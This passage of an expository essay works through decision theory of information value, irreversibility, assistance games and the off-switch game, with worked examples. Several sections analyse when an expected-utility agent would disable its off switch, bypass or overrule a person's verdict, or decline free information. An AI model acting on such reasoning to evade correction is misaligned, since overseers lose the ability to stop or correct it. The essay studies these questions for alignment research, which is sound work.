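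The theorem also requires the agent to maximise expected utility in the ordinary way. Lara Buchak argued in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) that it can be rational not to look at more evidence when the risk that it will mislead outweighs the likely benefit. In her theory, an agent may give extra weight to the worst outcomes. The agent values an option by starting from its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. If r(x) = x, the result is ordinary expected utility, and if r(x) = x², improvements count for less.

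*Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) applies this to a lottery with a hundred tickets. One option pays $1,000 whichever ticket the agent holds. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the rest. For an agent that values every dollar equally and has r(x) = x², the second option is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = 990.1, so it prefers the sure $1,000. Suppose it can first find out for free whether its ticket is one of the first eleven. If so, the second option is worth (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,653, and the agent will switch to it. If not, both options pay $1,000. Finding out is therefore equivalent to taking the second option, which the agent considers worse, so it refuses the information and would pay up to $9.90 to avoid it.

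Campbell-Moore and Salow cite a general result by Peter Wakker (1988) that covers this example. Good's conclusion fails for any theory that allows violations of the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, an outcome that two options share should not affect the choice between them. Wakker's result assumes that the agent predicts its own later choices and plans around them. An agent that could commit to a plan and stick to it would lose nothing by getting the information. Averaging over only the worst 10% of cases, which made the robot leave the shelf alone in an earlier example, also violates the principle. A designer who adopts that criterion for the sake of caution can no longer rely on the robot to accept every free answer.

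Bradley and Steele found a similar problem for agents that use ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones. Ten black and ten white marbles are split between two urns, ten to each, but the agent has no idea how the colours are distributed. A fair coin selects an urn, and the agent may bet that a marble drawn from it will be black, winning 3 if it is and losing 1 if it isn't. The probability of black is one half, so the bet has an expected value of 1. If the agent learns which urn the coin selected, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the expected value of the bet anything from −1 to 3. An agent that ranks options by their lowest possible expected utility will then turn down the bet and get 0. It can foresee this, so it would pay any amount less than 1 to avoid learning which urn was selected. Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which allows an agent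 to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires it to.

Evidential decision theory gives a third exception. It evaluates an act by what the act would indicate about the world, including things the act cannot cause. Skyrms uses Newcomb's problem, in which an experimenter has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she predicted that the subject would take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000. If an evidential decision theorist looks inside the box first, he will take both the box and the $1,000 whatever he sees. Looking would therefore be evidence that the box is empty, so he declines to look even though looking is free.

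### An agent that distrusts its own updating

All these agents depart from expected utility maximisation. Neth shows in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an ordinary expected utility maximiser can also refuse free information if it is not certain that it will conditionalise.

In Neth's example, Ann may bet on the second of two flips of a coin whose bias she does not know. A small bet wins 1 if she calls the flip correctly and loses 1 if she doesn't. A large bet wins 2 or loses 10. Before either flip, Ann thinks heads and tails are equally likely, so the small bet has an expected value of 0 and the large one −4, and she can do no better than decline. Someone then offers to let her see the first flip for free. If it lands heads, the correct update makes the probability of heads on the second flip 2/3. A small bet on heads is then worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, and a large bet is worth 2/3 × 2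 − 1/3 × 10 = −2. If it lands tails, bets on tails have the same values. If Ann were certain to update correctly, seeing the first flip would therefore be worth 1/3 to her.

But Ann thinks there is some probability ε that she will overreact and become 90% sure that the second flip will match the first. Neth has her choose the large bet in that case. (At exactly 90% the two bets look equally good to her, so strictly she has to overreact a little more than this.) By her present estimate, the large bet is worth −2. Seeing the first flip is therefore worth

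(1 − ε) × 1/3 − 2ε

This is negative if ε is more than 1/7. Ann should then refuse to look, even though looking is free and the result is relevant to her bet. Even if she never overreacts, the possibility that she might is enough reason to refuse.

The shelf example shows how doubt about one's own updating differs from doubt about the answer. Suppose the owner always answers truthfully, but the robot thinks there is a probability ε that it will mistake her answer for its opposite and act on it with full confidence. If it understands her correctly, asking is worth 9 as before. If it gets her answer backwards, it leaves clutter where it is and throws away things she wants, which is worth 0.1 × (−50) = −5. The gain from asking is therefore 9(1 − ε) − 5ε − 4, or 5 − 14ε. At an error rate of 10% this is 3.6, the same as when the owner was wrong 10% of the time. At 40%, a robot that knows the owner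 is often wrong ignores what she says and loses nothing by asking, but a robot that expects to act on its own mistakes can't protect itself this way, and asking leaves it 0.6 worse off.

In the 2025 paper, Neth gives two reasons why an advanced AI system might have such doubts. Exact conditionalisation is computationally intractable in general, so a real system will at best approximate it. Any physical system can also malfunction, and a sufficiently capable one would realise this. Neth concludes that Good's theorem does not apply to such systems, because even slight doubt about conditionalising will lead to refusal in some possible situation.

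That is logically correct, but in practice the amount of doubt matters. The robot at the shelf would refuse to ask only if it expected to reverse more than a third of the owner's answers. Smaller doubts matter when the information is worth little or when a misreading could be disastrous. For a machine that interprets ordinary requests fairly well, the inconvenience of asking is likely to prevent more questions than distrust of its own reasoning.

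### Why this is not a general habit of asking

A maximiser that meets all of Good's conditions may still ask very little. If no possible answer would change what it does, it is indifferent between asking and not asking when asking itself loses no utility, and it will not ask if asking loses any.

A truthful answer about the shelf is worth most when the robot is indifferent between clearing the shelf and leaving it, not when the robot is most uncertain. The robot is indifferent when the chance of clutter is five in six, and an answer is then worth about 8.3. At 50%, where uncertainty is greatest, an answer is worth 5, the same as at 90%. At 99% it is worth only 0.5, so if asking a question reduces utility by 1, the robot will clear the shelf without asking, with a 1% chance of destroying things the owner wanted.

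Safe alternatives also make questions less valuable. If the robot can also box the things, as in the earlier example, boxing has an expected utility of 5.3, so a truthful answer adds 3.7 instead of 5. If asking the owner reduces utility by 4, the robot boxes her things without asking. This may be reasonable, but she might have expected it to ask.

The theorem also gives no reason to prefer asking a person over other ways of finding out. The robot could watch what she uses, search her messages or try clearing one shelf to see how she reacts. If reading her diary would settle the matter and lose less utility than interrupting her, a maximiser will read it, unless its hypotheses about what she wants include privacy. When it does ask, it still decides for itself how to act on the answer, so asking a question is different from deferring to the person who answers it.

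## Why an expected utility maximiser waits

Sometimes the owner can't answer a question yet, but the robot knows an answer is coming. Whether it should wait depends on whether it could undo what it does in the meantime.

Suppose the robot looks after a garden that the owner will have for two more years. A tree shades the terrace. Each year without the tree is worth +5 to her if she likes sun and −5 if she likes shade, and each year with it is worth 0 either way. The robot thinks there is a 60% probability that she likes sun. She is too busy to discuss the garden now, but she has promised to do so after the first year.

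If the robot fells the tree now, its expected utility is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−5) = 1 in each year, or 2 in total. If it waits, it gets nothing in the first year and then fells the tree only if she wants sun, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 = 3. So it waits, even though she probably wants sun.

Now suppose the tree is in a pot, and the robot can wheel it away and back without any loss. Moving it at once is worth 1 in the first year. In the second year, the robot can leave the tree in its new place or bring it back, depending on what she says, and that choice is worth 3. The total is 4, while waiting is still worth 3, so the robot moves the tree straight away.

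Finally, suppose the tree is in the ground but the owner will never say what she wants. Waiting a year and then felling it is worth only 1, because the robot knows no more in the second year than in the first, so it should fell the tree now.

| | Act now | Wait a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree in the ground, answer after a year | 2 | 3 | Wait |
| Tree in a pot, answer after a year | 4 | 3 | Act |
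| Tree in the ground, no answer | 2 | 1 | Act |
| Tree in a pot, no answer | 2 | 1 | Act |

The robot starts out equally unsure of the owner's wishes in all four cases, but it waits in only one. It waits there because its action can't be undone and it expects to learn more about those wishes. If either condition is missing, it doesn't wait. A designer who wants the robot to spare the tree even when no answer is coming needs something else, such as a penalty on the robot's impact.

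### The irreversibility effect

Economists worked out this reasoning in the 1970s for decisions about wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that a planner who expects to learn more about the value of a wilderness should be more reluctant to develop it than one who ignores this. Claude Henry published a similar result that year and called it the irreversibility effect. Neither result relies on risk aversion, and the robot with the tree isn't risk-averse either, since it only adds up expected values.

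OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the argument with a forest. Leaving the forest standing for one period and then preserving it yields a total benefit of 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Leaving it for one period and then clearing it for farmland yields 140 either way. A planner who waits can therefore preserve the forest if it is valuable and clear it otherwise. Waiting also beats a promise to preserve the forest for ever, because a planner who waits can still choose to preserve it. The same is true in the garden, where a robot that could never fell the tree would get 0 instead of 3.

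Arrow and Fisher called their correction for lost flexibility quasi-option value. In the garden, a robot that overlooks the coming answer values felling the tree now at 2 and waiting at 1, so felling it now seems better by 1. Taking the answer into account raises the value of waiting to 3. This increase of 2 is the quasi-option value, and subtracting it from the apparent advantage of felling now leaves −1, so the robot should wait.

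In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) distinguishes this quantity from the option value used in financial economics, which is the net gain from waiting after subtracting what the agent gives up. In the garden example, the net gain is 3 − 2 = 1. The OECD chapter, however, calls the net gain "quasi-option value". Both measures lead to the same decision.

The calculation is the same whether the agent is unsure what a forest is worth, like the economists' planner, or what its owner wants, like the robot. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies this setting to machines in a "delayed specification assistance game". The agent has a probability distribution over reward functions, can learn nothing about the true one before a set time, and knows it from then on. The person can convey the whole reward function in a single turn. The paper describes this as simplistic,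 and real owners will usually explain less, and less clearly.

### When waiting is worth it

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, credit Arrow, Fisher and Henry with showing that delay is optimal under these conditions even when waiting has a cost. This is true only up to a point, because the prospect of learning raises the standard an irreversible action has to meet but doesn't rule the action out. The robot would fell the tree whenever sun was more than 50% likely if it expected no answer, but if an answer was due after a year, sun would have to be more than two-thirds likely. At 70%, felling the tree now is worth 4 and waiting is worth 3.5, so the robot doesn't wait.

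The owner's answer also has to be reliable enough. If it will be right with probability q, and q is at least 0.6, waiting is worth 5q − 2. This exceeds the 2 from acting now only if q is above 0.8. A robot that expects her to be right less often than that, perhaps because she is vague or forgetful, will fell the tree without waiting.

Few actions are completely reversible or completely irreversible. Suppose the robot can replace a felled tree with a mature one, at a loss of c. If c is less than 5, it will replace the tree whenever the owner turns out to want shade, and felling the tree now is worth 4 − 0.4c. Waiting is better if c is above 2.5. An action can therefore count as irreversible for an expected utility maximiser even if it is physically possible to undo. The threshold depends on the probabilities and on what the robot loses by waiting, so a designer can't set a single threshold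 in advance for all actions.

Whether the robot waits also depends on how long the answer takes. If the owner were keeping the garden for ten years, the robot would still wait six years for an answer, because acting on it for the remaining four years is worth 12, while felling the tree now is worth 10. It would not wait seven years, because the remaining three are worth only 9.

Waiting can also close off options, and an agent that treats inaction as automatically safe will get such cases wrong. If the only tree surgeon in the area is about to retire, a robot that waits may never be able to have the tree felled. Waiting is then worth 0 and acting now is worth 2. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests judging such cases by how far a similar action later could still bring similar benefits at similarly low risk. The OECD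 chapter describes two kinds of irreversibility in climate policy. Spending on emission cuts may be impossible to recover, but warming that builds up while governments wait may be impossible to reverse.

In other cases, the agent can learn only by acting. Suppose the owner can find out whether she likes a sunny terrace only by sitting on one. Moving the tree is worth 4 if it is in a pot, and felling it is worth 2 if it is in the ground. In both cases, waiting a year is worth 1, and the robot learns nothing by waiting. The prospect of learning is now a reason to look for a reversible trial, such as setting a table in a sunny part of the garden, rather than a reason to wait. A trial that settled the question at once would be worth up to 4, because the robot could then fell the tree only if she liked the sun, raising its expected utility from 2 to 6.

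There is little economic evidence on how often option value changes real decisions. The OECD chapter reports that Bulte and colleagues (2002) estimated it for tropical forests in Costa Rica and found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that ordinary questions of valuation mattered considerably more. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about water quality in Clear Lake, Iowa, giving up the chance to learn for a year reduced what respondents would pay by more than 75% of their average total willingness to pay. Neither study bears directly on household robots, but they suggest that a designer would have to estimate the effect case by case.

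### Why more information need not mean more flexibility

*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) considers an agent that can either make a wholly irreversible choice now or keep both options open. The value of the irreversible choice doesn't depend on how much the agent will learn later, because the agent won't be able to act on it. Better information can only raise the value of keeping both options open, so an agent that would wait for a vague answer would also wait for a clear one. This result holds very generally.

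The result extends to some choices that come in degrees. In one of Epstein's models, a planner decides how much farmland to turn into highways. The planner can pave more land later but can't restore any. If the total benefit is the sum of the benefits in the two periods, a planner who expects better information paves less land at first, as Arrow and Fisher's argument suggests.

In a model of saving, however, the prospect of learning more need not make a person save more, even though spending in the first period is irreversible. She divides her wealth among three periods and learns something about the return on an investment before the second. Better information makes each pound she saves more useful, because she will invest it more wisely, and this encourages saving. But it also makes her better off in the later periods, so she can afford to spend more in the first.

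Epstein showed that the balance depends on her relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly an extra pound loses value to her as she gets richer. The prospect of more information makes her save more if this number is below 1 and less if it is above 1, and has no effect if it is exactly 1.

For example, suppose the investment either quadruples her money or cuts it to a quarter, with equal probability, and she neither discounts the future nor earns interest before she invests. With a relative risk aversion of one half, she saves 71.9% of her wealth in the first period if she will learn nothing about the return before investing, and 73.8% if she will learn it. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the prospect of learning the return lowers her saving from 71.1% to 70.3%, which leaves her a little less flexibility.

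Economists have disagreed about how much this matters. Narain and colleagues argued that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than Epstein's paper and later work suggested. They judged a choice by how close it comes to the one that leaves the most flexibility, and by this measure the effect holds even in Epstein's model of a firm that must order machinery before it knows the price of its product. They considered the remaining exceptions special and probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also defends the effect but finds that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. Epstein's saver with a relative risk aversion of 2 is less willing to do this than one with a relative risk aversion below 1. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about all-or-nothing development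 must be modified when the developer can choose any level in between.

Epstein's general result applies when the robot is deciding whether to fell a tree, because it either fells the tree or leaves it. If the robot is instead deciding how much of the owner's firewood to burn before she explains her plans for the winter, the prospect of her explanation could in principle lead it to burn more now.

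Epstein also found no general relationship between how expecting more information affects the first decision and how being less uncertain at the start affects it. The two changes can shift the decision in opposite directions. To predict an agent's caution, a designer therefore has to consider what the agent expects to learn as well as how uncertain it is.

### Learning and acting in one plan

So far the robot has had one decision to make, and waiting has meant doing nothing. Most tasks have many steps, and often only some depend on the missing answer. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, analyses how an ideal agent would handle such tasks. Shah explained the paper on the podcast TalkRL.

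The paper compares two designs. In reward learning, one module works out what the person wants, and a second module acts on the result. The first module may pass on a probability distribution over reward functions, but the machine asks no more questions once the second module starts acting. In assistance, a single policy covers both learning and acting. As in the assistance game, the machine tries to maximise a reward function that only the person knows, and it learns about that function because this will help it act better later.

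Shah's main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. She is at the office, where the robot can't reach her, and it doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, and the robot expects to learn her choice later. An assistive robot can therefore plan to make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask which filling she wants and then add it.

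Suppose that Alice is equally likely to want each of the three fillings, the right pie on time is worth 9 and the wrong pie is worth nothing. Waiting until she gets home to start loses 3, and asking her loses 1. A robot that guesses has an expected utility of 9 ÷ 3 = 3. One that does nothing until it has asked her gets 9 − 3 − 1 = 5. One that makes the crust first and then asks her gets 9 − 1 = 8, because it delays only the filling, the step that is hard to undo and depends on her answer.

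Groundwork can be worth doing even if it isn't useful under every hypothesis. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Alice no longer wants a pie at all. Making the crust early still saves the delay in the other 90% of cases, which is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on average. The robot should make the crust early unless wasting it would lose more than 27.

A reward-learning robot can't form this plan, because it has to finish learning before it first acts. If it starts before Alice gets home, it has to guess the filling. The same problem arises in the garden. Once the robot's acting module takes over, it treats its uncertainty as permanent, so it values felling the tree at 2 and waiting at 1, and it fells the tree even if the owner's answer is on its way. A designer could keep the acting module switched off until the owner answers, but then nobody would water the garden for a year.

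Another of the two benefits Shah described is that an assistive robot asks only questions that bear on what it is likely to do. A new household robot that only tried to learn its owner's whole reward function might ask when she likes to eat dinner, then what colour she would paint the house, then where she would hide if aliens arrived from Mars. All three answers would reveal something about her preferences, but only an agent that also predicts which situations will arise can tell that the last question can wait.

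An assistive robot can also learn from what a person does while it is helping her. If it sees her collecting ingredients for a pie while it loads the dishwasher, it can fetch a mixing bowl and an egg beater. A reward-learning robot could watch her bake one pie and help with the next, but it couldn't start helping partway through the first.

According to Shah, reward learning is equivalent to a restricted form of assistance in which all communication comes before any other action. An ideal assistive agent can do at least as well, because it can still communicate first and act afterwards whenever that is best.

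The paper describes the ideal solution to a mathematical problem and leaves open how to build a machine that finds it. *Scalably Solving Assistance Games* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues) identifies two obstacles in complex settings: the planning problem is intractable, and the machine needs an accurate model of how its user behaves. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) presents what it describes as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version of the game, in which the assistant sees only the person's actions. It measures how far the pair's total utility falls short of what the best joint policies would have achieved in hindsight.

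Approximate planning can remove the caution. If the robot in the garden saves computation by looking only one year ahead, it values felling the tree at 1 and leaving it at 0. It fells the tree because the owner's answer comes too late to be included in the calculation.

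## When an expected utility maximiser lets a person overrule it

Deference goes further than asking or waiting, because the robot proposes an action and then does what the person decides, even if the person says no. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out when a maximiser would accept this arrangement.

### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a person and a robot. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the person. She knows what U is, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

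- It can act at once and bypass her, for example by disabling its off switch. This yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can defer, by proposing the action and waiting. She then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

Both players receive the same payoff, as in any assistance game. The off switch can stand for any kind of refusal. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues stress in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) that the model covers every situation in which a machine can leave a decision to a person.

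Let π(U) be the probability that she lets the action go ahead when it is worth U, and let E stand for the expected value according to the robot's beliefs. The incentive to defer, Δ, is the value of deferring minus the value of the best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

Deferring and acting at once lead to different results only if she refuses, in which case deferring yields 0 instead of U. Deferring is therefore better than acting if the actions she would refuse are harmful on average. Deferring and switching off lead to different results only if she approves, so deferring is better than switching off if the actions she would approve are beneficial on average. The incentive is the smaller of these two gains:

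Δ = min( E[−U · (1 − π(U))], E[U · π(U)] )

### A person who never makes mistakes

Suppose she approves the action whenever U is at least 0 and refuses it otherwise. The first gain is then the probability that the action is harmful times the average harm it would do. The second is the probability that it is beneficial times the average benefit. Neither can be negative, so deferring is never worse than the best alternative. If the robot thinks the action could be either harmful or beneficial, both gains are positive and deferring is strictly better. This is the first theorem in *The Off-Switch Game*.

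Russell's *Human Compatible* gives an example, which Neth retells, of a software assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking it outright has an expected utility of 10. If Rob defers, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The incentive to defer is the difference, 8, which equals the 40% chance that she refuses times the average loss of 20 that her refusal prevents.

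Rob gains because Alice's verdict is informative, like a truthful answer in Good's theorem. Rob learns from it whether U is positive or negative, which is all Rob needs to know to make this decision.

The theorem holds even if the robot is almost sure the action is good, but the incentive is then small. In a second case, Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90. Booking is worth 40 and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the incentive is only 0.5. If Rob knew exactly what the hotel was worth, the incentive would be zero, and he would be indifferent between consulting Alice and bypassing her.

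The argument also depends on why the person presses the switch. If lightning were equally likely to switch Rob off whether the hotel was good or bad for Alice, the expected utility of leaving the switch exposed would lie between those of booking and doing nothing, so it could not exceed the better of the two. Rob gains from leaving the switch to Alice only because she is more likely to use it when the hotel is bad for her.

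### A person who sometimes makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has fairly accurate information about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

To model less extreme cases, they assume that the person is noisily rational, meaning that she is more likely to make a mistake when little is at stake:

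π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

At β = 0 she never errs, and as β grows her verdicts become more like coin tosses. Their second theorem applies if the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is the slope of π, or how quickly her probability of approving rises as the action gets better. C is the event that she corrects the robot by refusing an action it expects to be good or approving one it expects to be bad.

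The proof uses the fact that, when U is normally distributed, the value of deferring to the person, E[U · π(U)], equals μ · E[π(U)] + σ² · E[π′(U)]. If μ is positive, the best alternative is to act at once, which is worth μ. The advantage of deferring is then the variance term, σ² · E[π′(U)], minus μ times the probability that she refuses. If μ is negative, the best alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0, so the advantage is the variance term minus |μ| times the probability that she approves.

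The second term, |μ| · Pr(C), is what the robot would expect to lose if her corrections had nothing to do with U, as with lightning. The first term is what it gains because her verdicts depend on U. This gain is large if the robot is very uncertain about U and her verdicts depend strongly on it.

Suppose Rob's beliefs about the hotel have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. Alice judges the hotel by its true worth to her plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 40, which is easier to calculate with than the formula for π above and has much the same effect. The gain is about 7.0 and the loss about 4.2, so Rob's incentive to defer is about 2.8, and he defers. If the standard deviation of Rob's beliefs is only 10, the gain is 0.9 and the loss 4.0. Rob then books the hotel without asking, because he has less to learn from Alice even though she is as reliable as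 before.

A designer might therefore want to make the machine more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this with a robot that serves many customers and gets a noisy indication of what each one wants. The designer can program it to treat that indication as noisier than it is. The extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but reduced the value it produced, which was highest when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian update. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. If Rob disregards most of what Alice has said about hotels, it will ask her before it books, but it will often propose the wrong hotel.

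### Uncertainty that comes from data

The off-switch game starts with the robot already uncertain and doesn't explain how that uncertainty arose. Benavoli and colleagues filled this gap by recasting the game as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends a message to the other, who then acts on it. The person's private information is her utility function and the random errors in her judgement. Her message is a set of choices between pairs of options. The robot uses these choices to estimate her utility function and then suggests an alternative to what she was about to do. In their example, an employee of an online shop is about to refund a customer immediately, when it might be better to ask for the product back first.

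The robot can put its suggestion into effect, leave things as they are or defer to her. Its best choice depends on whether she makes mistakes and whether it is uncertain about her utility:

| | Robot certain of her utility | Robot uncertain of her utility |
|---|---|---|
| Person fully rational | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Person of limited rationality | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal in some cases |

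The bottom row contains Benavoli and colleagues' main result. A robot that is certain of a fallible person's utility learns nothing from her verdict and risks a mistake by accepting it, so it will bypass her even when its estimate is wrong. They conclude that designers should not use models that give a single estimate of her utility with no measure of uncertainty.

In 1,000 simulations, the robot learned from 30 noisy preferences. A robot that used a single best estimate never deferred. Three methods that represented uncertainty with different degrees of accuracy led to similar decisions, so a machine can have a reason to defer even if it can't do the exact Bayesian calculation. The main result also holds in a second model of limited rationality, in which the person can't tell two options apart if they are nearly equal in value to her.

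The top row also changes if sending a message reduces the person's utility. A robot that is certain of the person's preferences then never defers, even to a fully rational person, and an uncertain robot defers only if the expected gain exceeds that reduction. If interrupting Alice reduces her utility by 1, Rob should still ask about the first hotel, where the incentive is 8, but not about the second, where it is 0.5. Benavoli and colleagues advise a person who values her supervisory role not to penalise the machine for sending messages.

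In these results, the robot must be uncertain to have a reason to defer, but uncertainty alone is not enough. In most real cases the robot is uncertain and the person makes errors (the bottom right cell), and whether the robot should defer depends on how large its uncertainty is compared with her errors. The proofs also assume that the robot knows how noisy her choices are. A robot that overestimates how often she makes mistakes will defer less often than it should.

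### How few errors it takes

Neth uses the second hotel to show how little it can take to stop a machine from deferring. Suppose there is a probability ε that the verdict Rob receives is the opposite of what Alice really prefers. Deferring is then worth

0.9 · (1 − ε) · 45 + 0.1 · ε · (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε

Booking without asking is worth 40, so it is better than deferring if the error rate ε is above about 1.2%. For the first hotel, deferring is worth 18 − 26ε and booking is worth 10, so Rob defers unless ε is above about 31%. The more confident a machine is that its plan is good, the fewer errors it will tolerate. Neth notes that for any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident machine won't defer.

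Such errors could arise, for example, if Rob mishears Alice, or if she lies, deceives herself or misstates her preferences for strategic reasons. A designer could try to make Rob ignore these possibilities, but Neth argues that a machine needs an accurate model of human psychology for many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

Wängberg and colleagues had already derived a more general condition, which applies to any beliefs about U. It also allows the person to be more reliable about harmful actions than about beneficial ones. Deferring is better than acting at once if

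Pr(harmful) · r · L > Pr(beneficial) · w · G

Here r is the probability that she refuses a harmful action, L is the average harm such an action would do, w is the probability that she refuses a beneficial action, and G is the average benefit lost when she does. The left side is the harm her refusals prevent, and the right side is the benefit lost because of them. For the second hotel, these are 0.5 · (1 − ε) and 40.5 · ε, which gives Neth's threshold again.

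Wängberg and colleagues derive the condition by treating a mistaken person as someone trying to minimise her own utility, which Benavoli and colleagues call unrealistic. It also makes her as likely to be wrong about a hotel worth 90 to her as about one worth 1, whereas real mistakes may be more common in close cases. Suppose Alice tosses a coin if the second hotel is worth between −5 and 5 to her, and is otherwise always right. She is wrong 5% of the time, about four times Neth's threshold of 1.2%, but deferring is worth 0.85 × 47.5 = 40.4, which is still better than booking. It is therefore much safer to defer to people who are unsure about close calls but reliable about disasters. Neth's threshold applies to errors that are equally likely whatever is at stake, as when Rob mishears yes as no.

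### Why deferring is not the same as learning

In Neth's example, Rob satisfies all the conditions of Good's theorem, so hearing Alice's verdict can't reduce its expected utility. Rob may still refuse to defer, because deferring, unlike only listening, takes away its option to go ahead if Alice says no.

Suppose the error rate is 2%. If Alice refuses, the probability that she would like the hotel falls from 90% to about 16%. Booking it is still worth about 2.8 on average, because she would gain 45 on average if she likes it and lose only 5 if she doesn't. Rob would therefore prefer to book it even though she probably means her refusal. Deferring to her is worth about 39.7, while listening and then choosing freely is worth 40, the same as not asking, because Rob books the hotel whatever she says. Neth calls it "cold comfort" that such a machine still has a reason to listen.

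If the errors are independent, Rob can do better by asking again after a refusal and dropping the booking only if Alice refuses twice. This plan is worth about 40.46, almost as much as deferring to a person who never errs. A second question helps if Rob misheard the first answer, but not if Alice is lying or deceiving herself, because she will probably give the same answer again.

Rob might also learn about Alice's preferences without giving her a veto. *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges an important limitation of its model, which is that the person's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information about its objective. If there are other sources, the robot might do best to disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself. For example, Rob could read Alice's hotel reviews. Her verdict would then be useful only to the extent that it added information to those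 reviews.

### When each side knows something the other does not

So far we have assumed that the person knows everything relevant about the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that a machine can have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person.

In the main example, an assistant is helping someone delete files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the value of running the code for each combination, and not running it is worth 0.

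| | Legacy code, made for 1.0 | Modern code, made for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes version 1.0, while legacy code on version 2.0 only fails to delete the files. If the assistant always defers, she can't tell which code it has, so her best policy is to refuse if she has version 1.0, where she might lose 5, and approve if she has version 2.0. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

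The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and defers only when it has modern code. She uses the same policy as before, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that no other combination of policies does as well. The assistant bypasses her in half of all cases because she lacks the information to make a good decision about legacy code.

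If one side knows everything the other knows, it can safely make every decision. A machine can therefore always defer to a person who knows everything it knows, as in the original off-switch game, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Communication can create either situation. If the assistant can tell the person which code it has, she can approve exactly when the code matches her system, and the expected payoff is 2. If she tells the assistant which version of the system she has, it can decide for itself, and the expected payoff is again 2.

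Garber and colleagues prove that letting the assistant tell the person more can make it defer less often if communication is limited. For example, a kitchen robot has the ingredients for one of three dishes, and its owner is expecting one of three guests. The robot knows only which dish it can make, and the owner knows only which guest is coming. All nine combinations are equally likely, and serving nothing is worth 0.

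| | Ann is coming | Ben is coming | Cal is coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut curry | 10 | −6 | −10 |
| Fish pie | −6 | 10 | −10 |
| Pasta | 5 | 5 | −4 |

If the robot can ask only whether it should cook, it does best to ask every time. The owner approves unless Cal is coming, and the expected payoff is 18 / 9 = 2. Suppose the robot also has a light that can be red or green. Its best plan is to show red when it asks about curry and green when it asks about fish pie. The owner then approves the curry only for Ann and the pie only for Ben. That leaves no colour for pasta, and if the robot asked about pasta with a red light, she would take it for curry and turn it down for Ben. The robot therefore cooks pasta without asking, and this plan raises the expected payoff to 26 / 9, or about 2.9. With a third colour, it would go back to asking every time.

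Giving the person more information can also make the machine defer less. Garber and colleagues show this in a variant of the file example with three versions of the operating system. When the person can see only the first digit of her version number, the assistant defers whichever type of code it has, and the expected payoff is 1. When she can see the whole number, the expected payoff rises to 4/3, but the assistant runs one of its two types of code without asking.

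In all these cases the person benefits from the machine's decision not to defer. Garber and colleagues argue that she may still have reason to object, because the payoff in the model may not capture everything she cares about. A machine that avoids shutdown to get a higher payoff may then be acting against her wishes. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, report another unexpected result from a game with two machines and one supervisor, where a machine sometimes seeks more supervision as the supervisor becomes less rational.

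### Whether a machine should obey a verdict it doubts

One reply to Neth is that a machine with good reason to doubt a verdict should not always obey it. If Alice has asked for a quiet room on every trip and today seems to have chosen one above a nightclub, a good human assistant would hesitate to book it.

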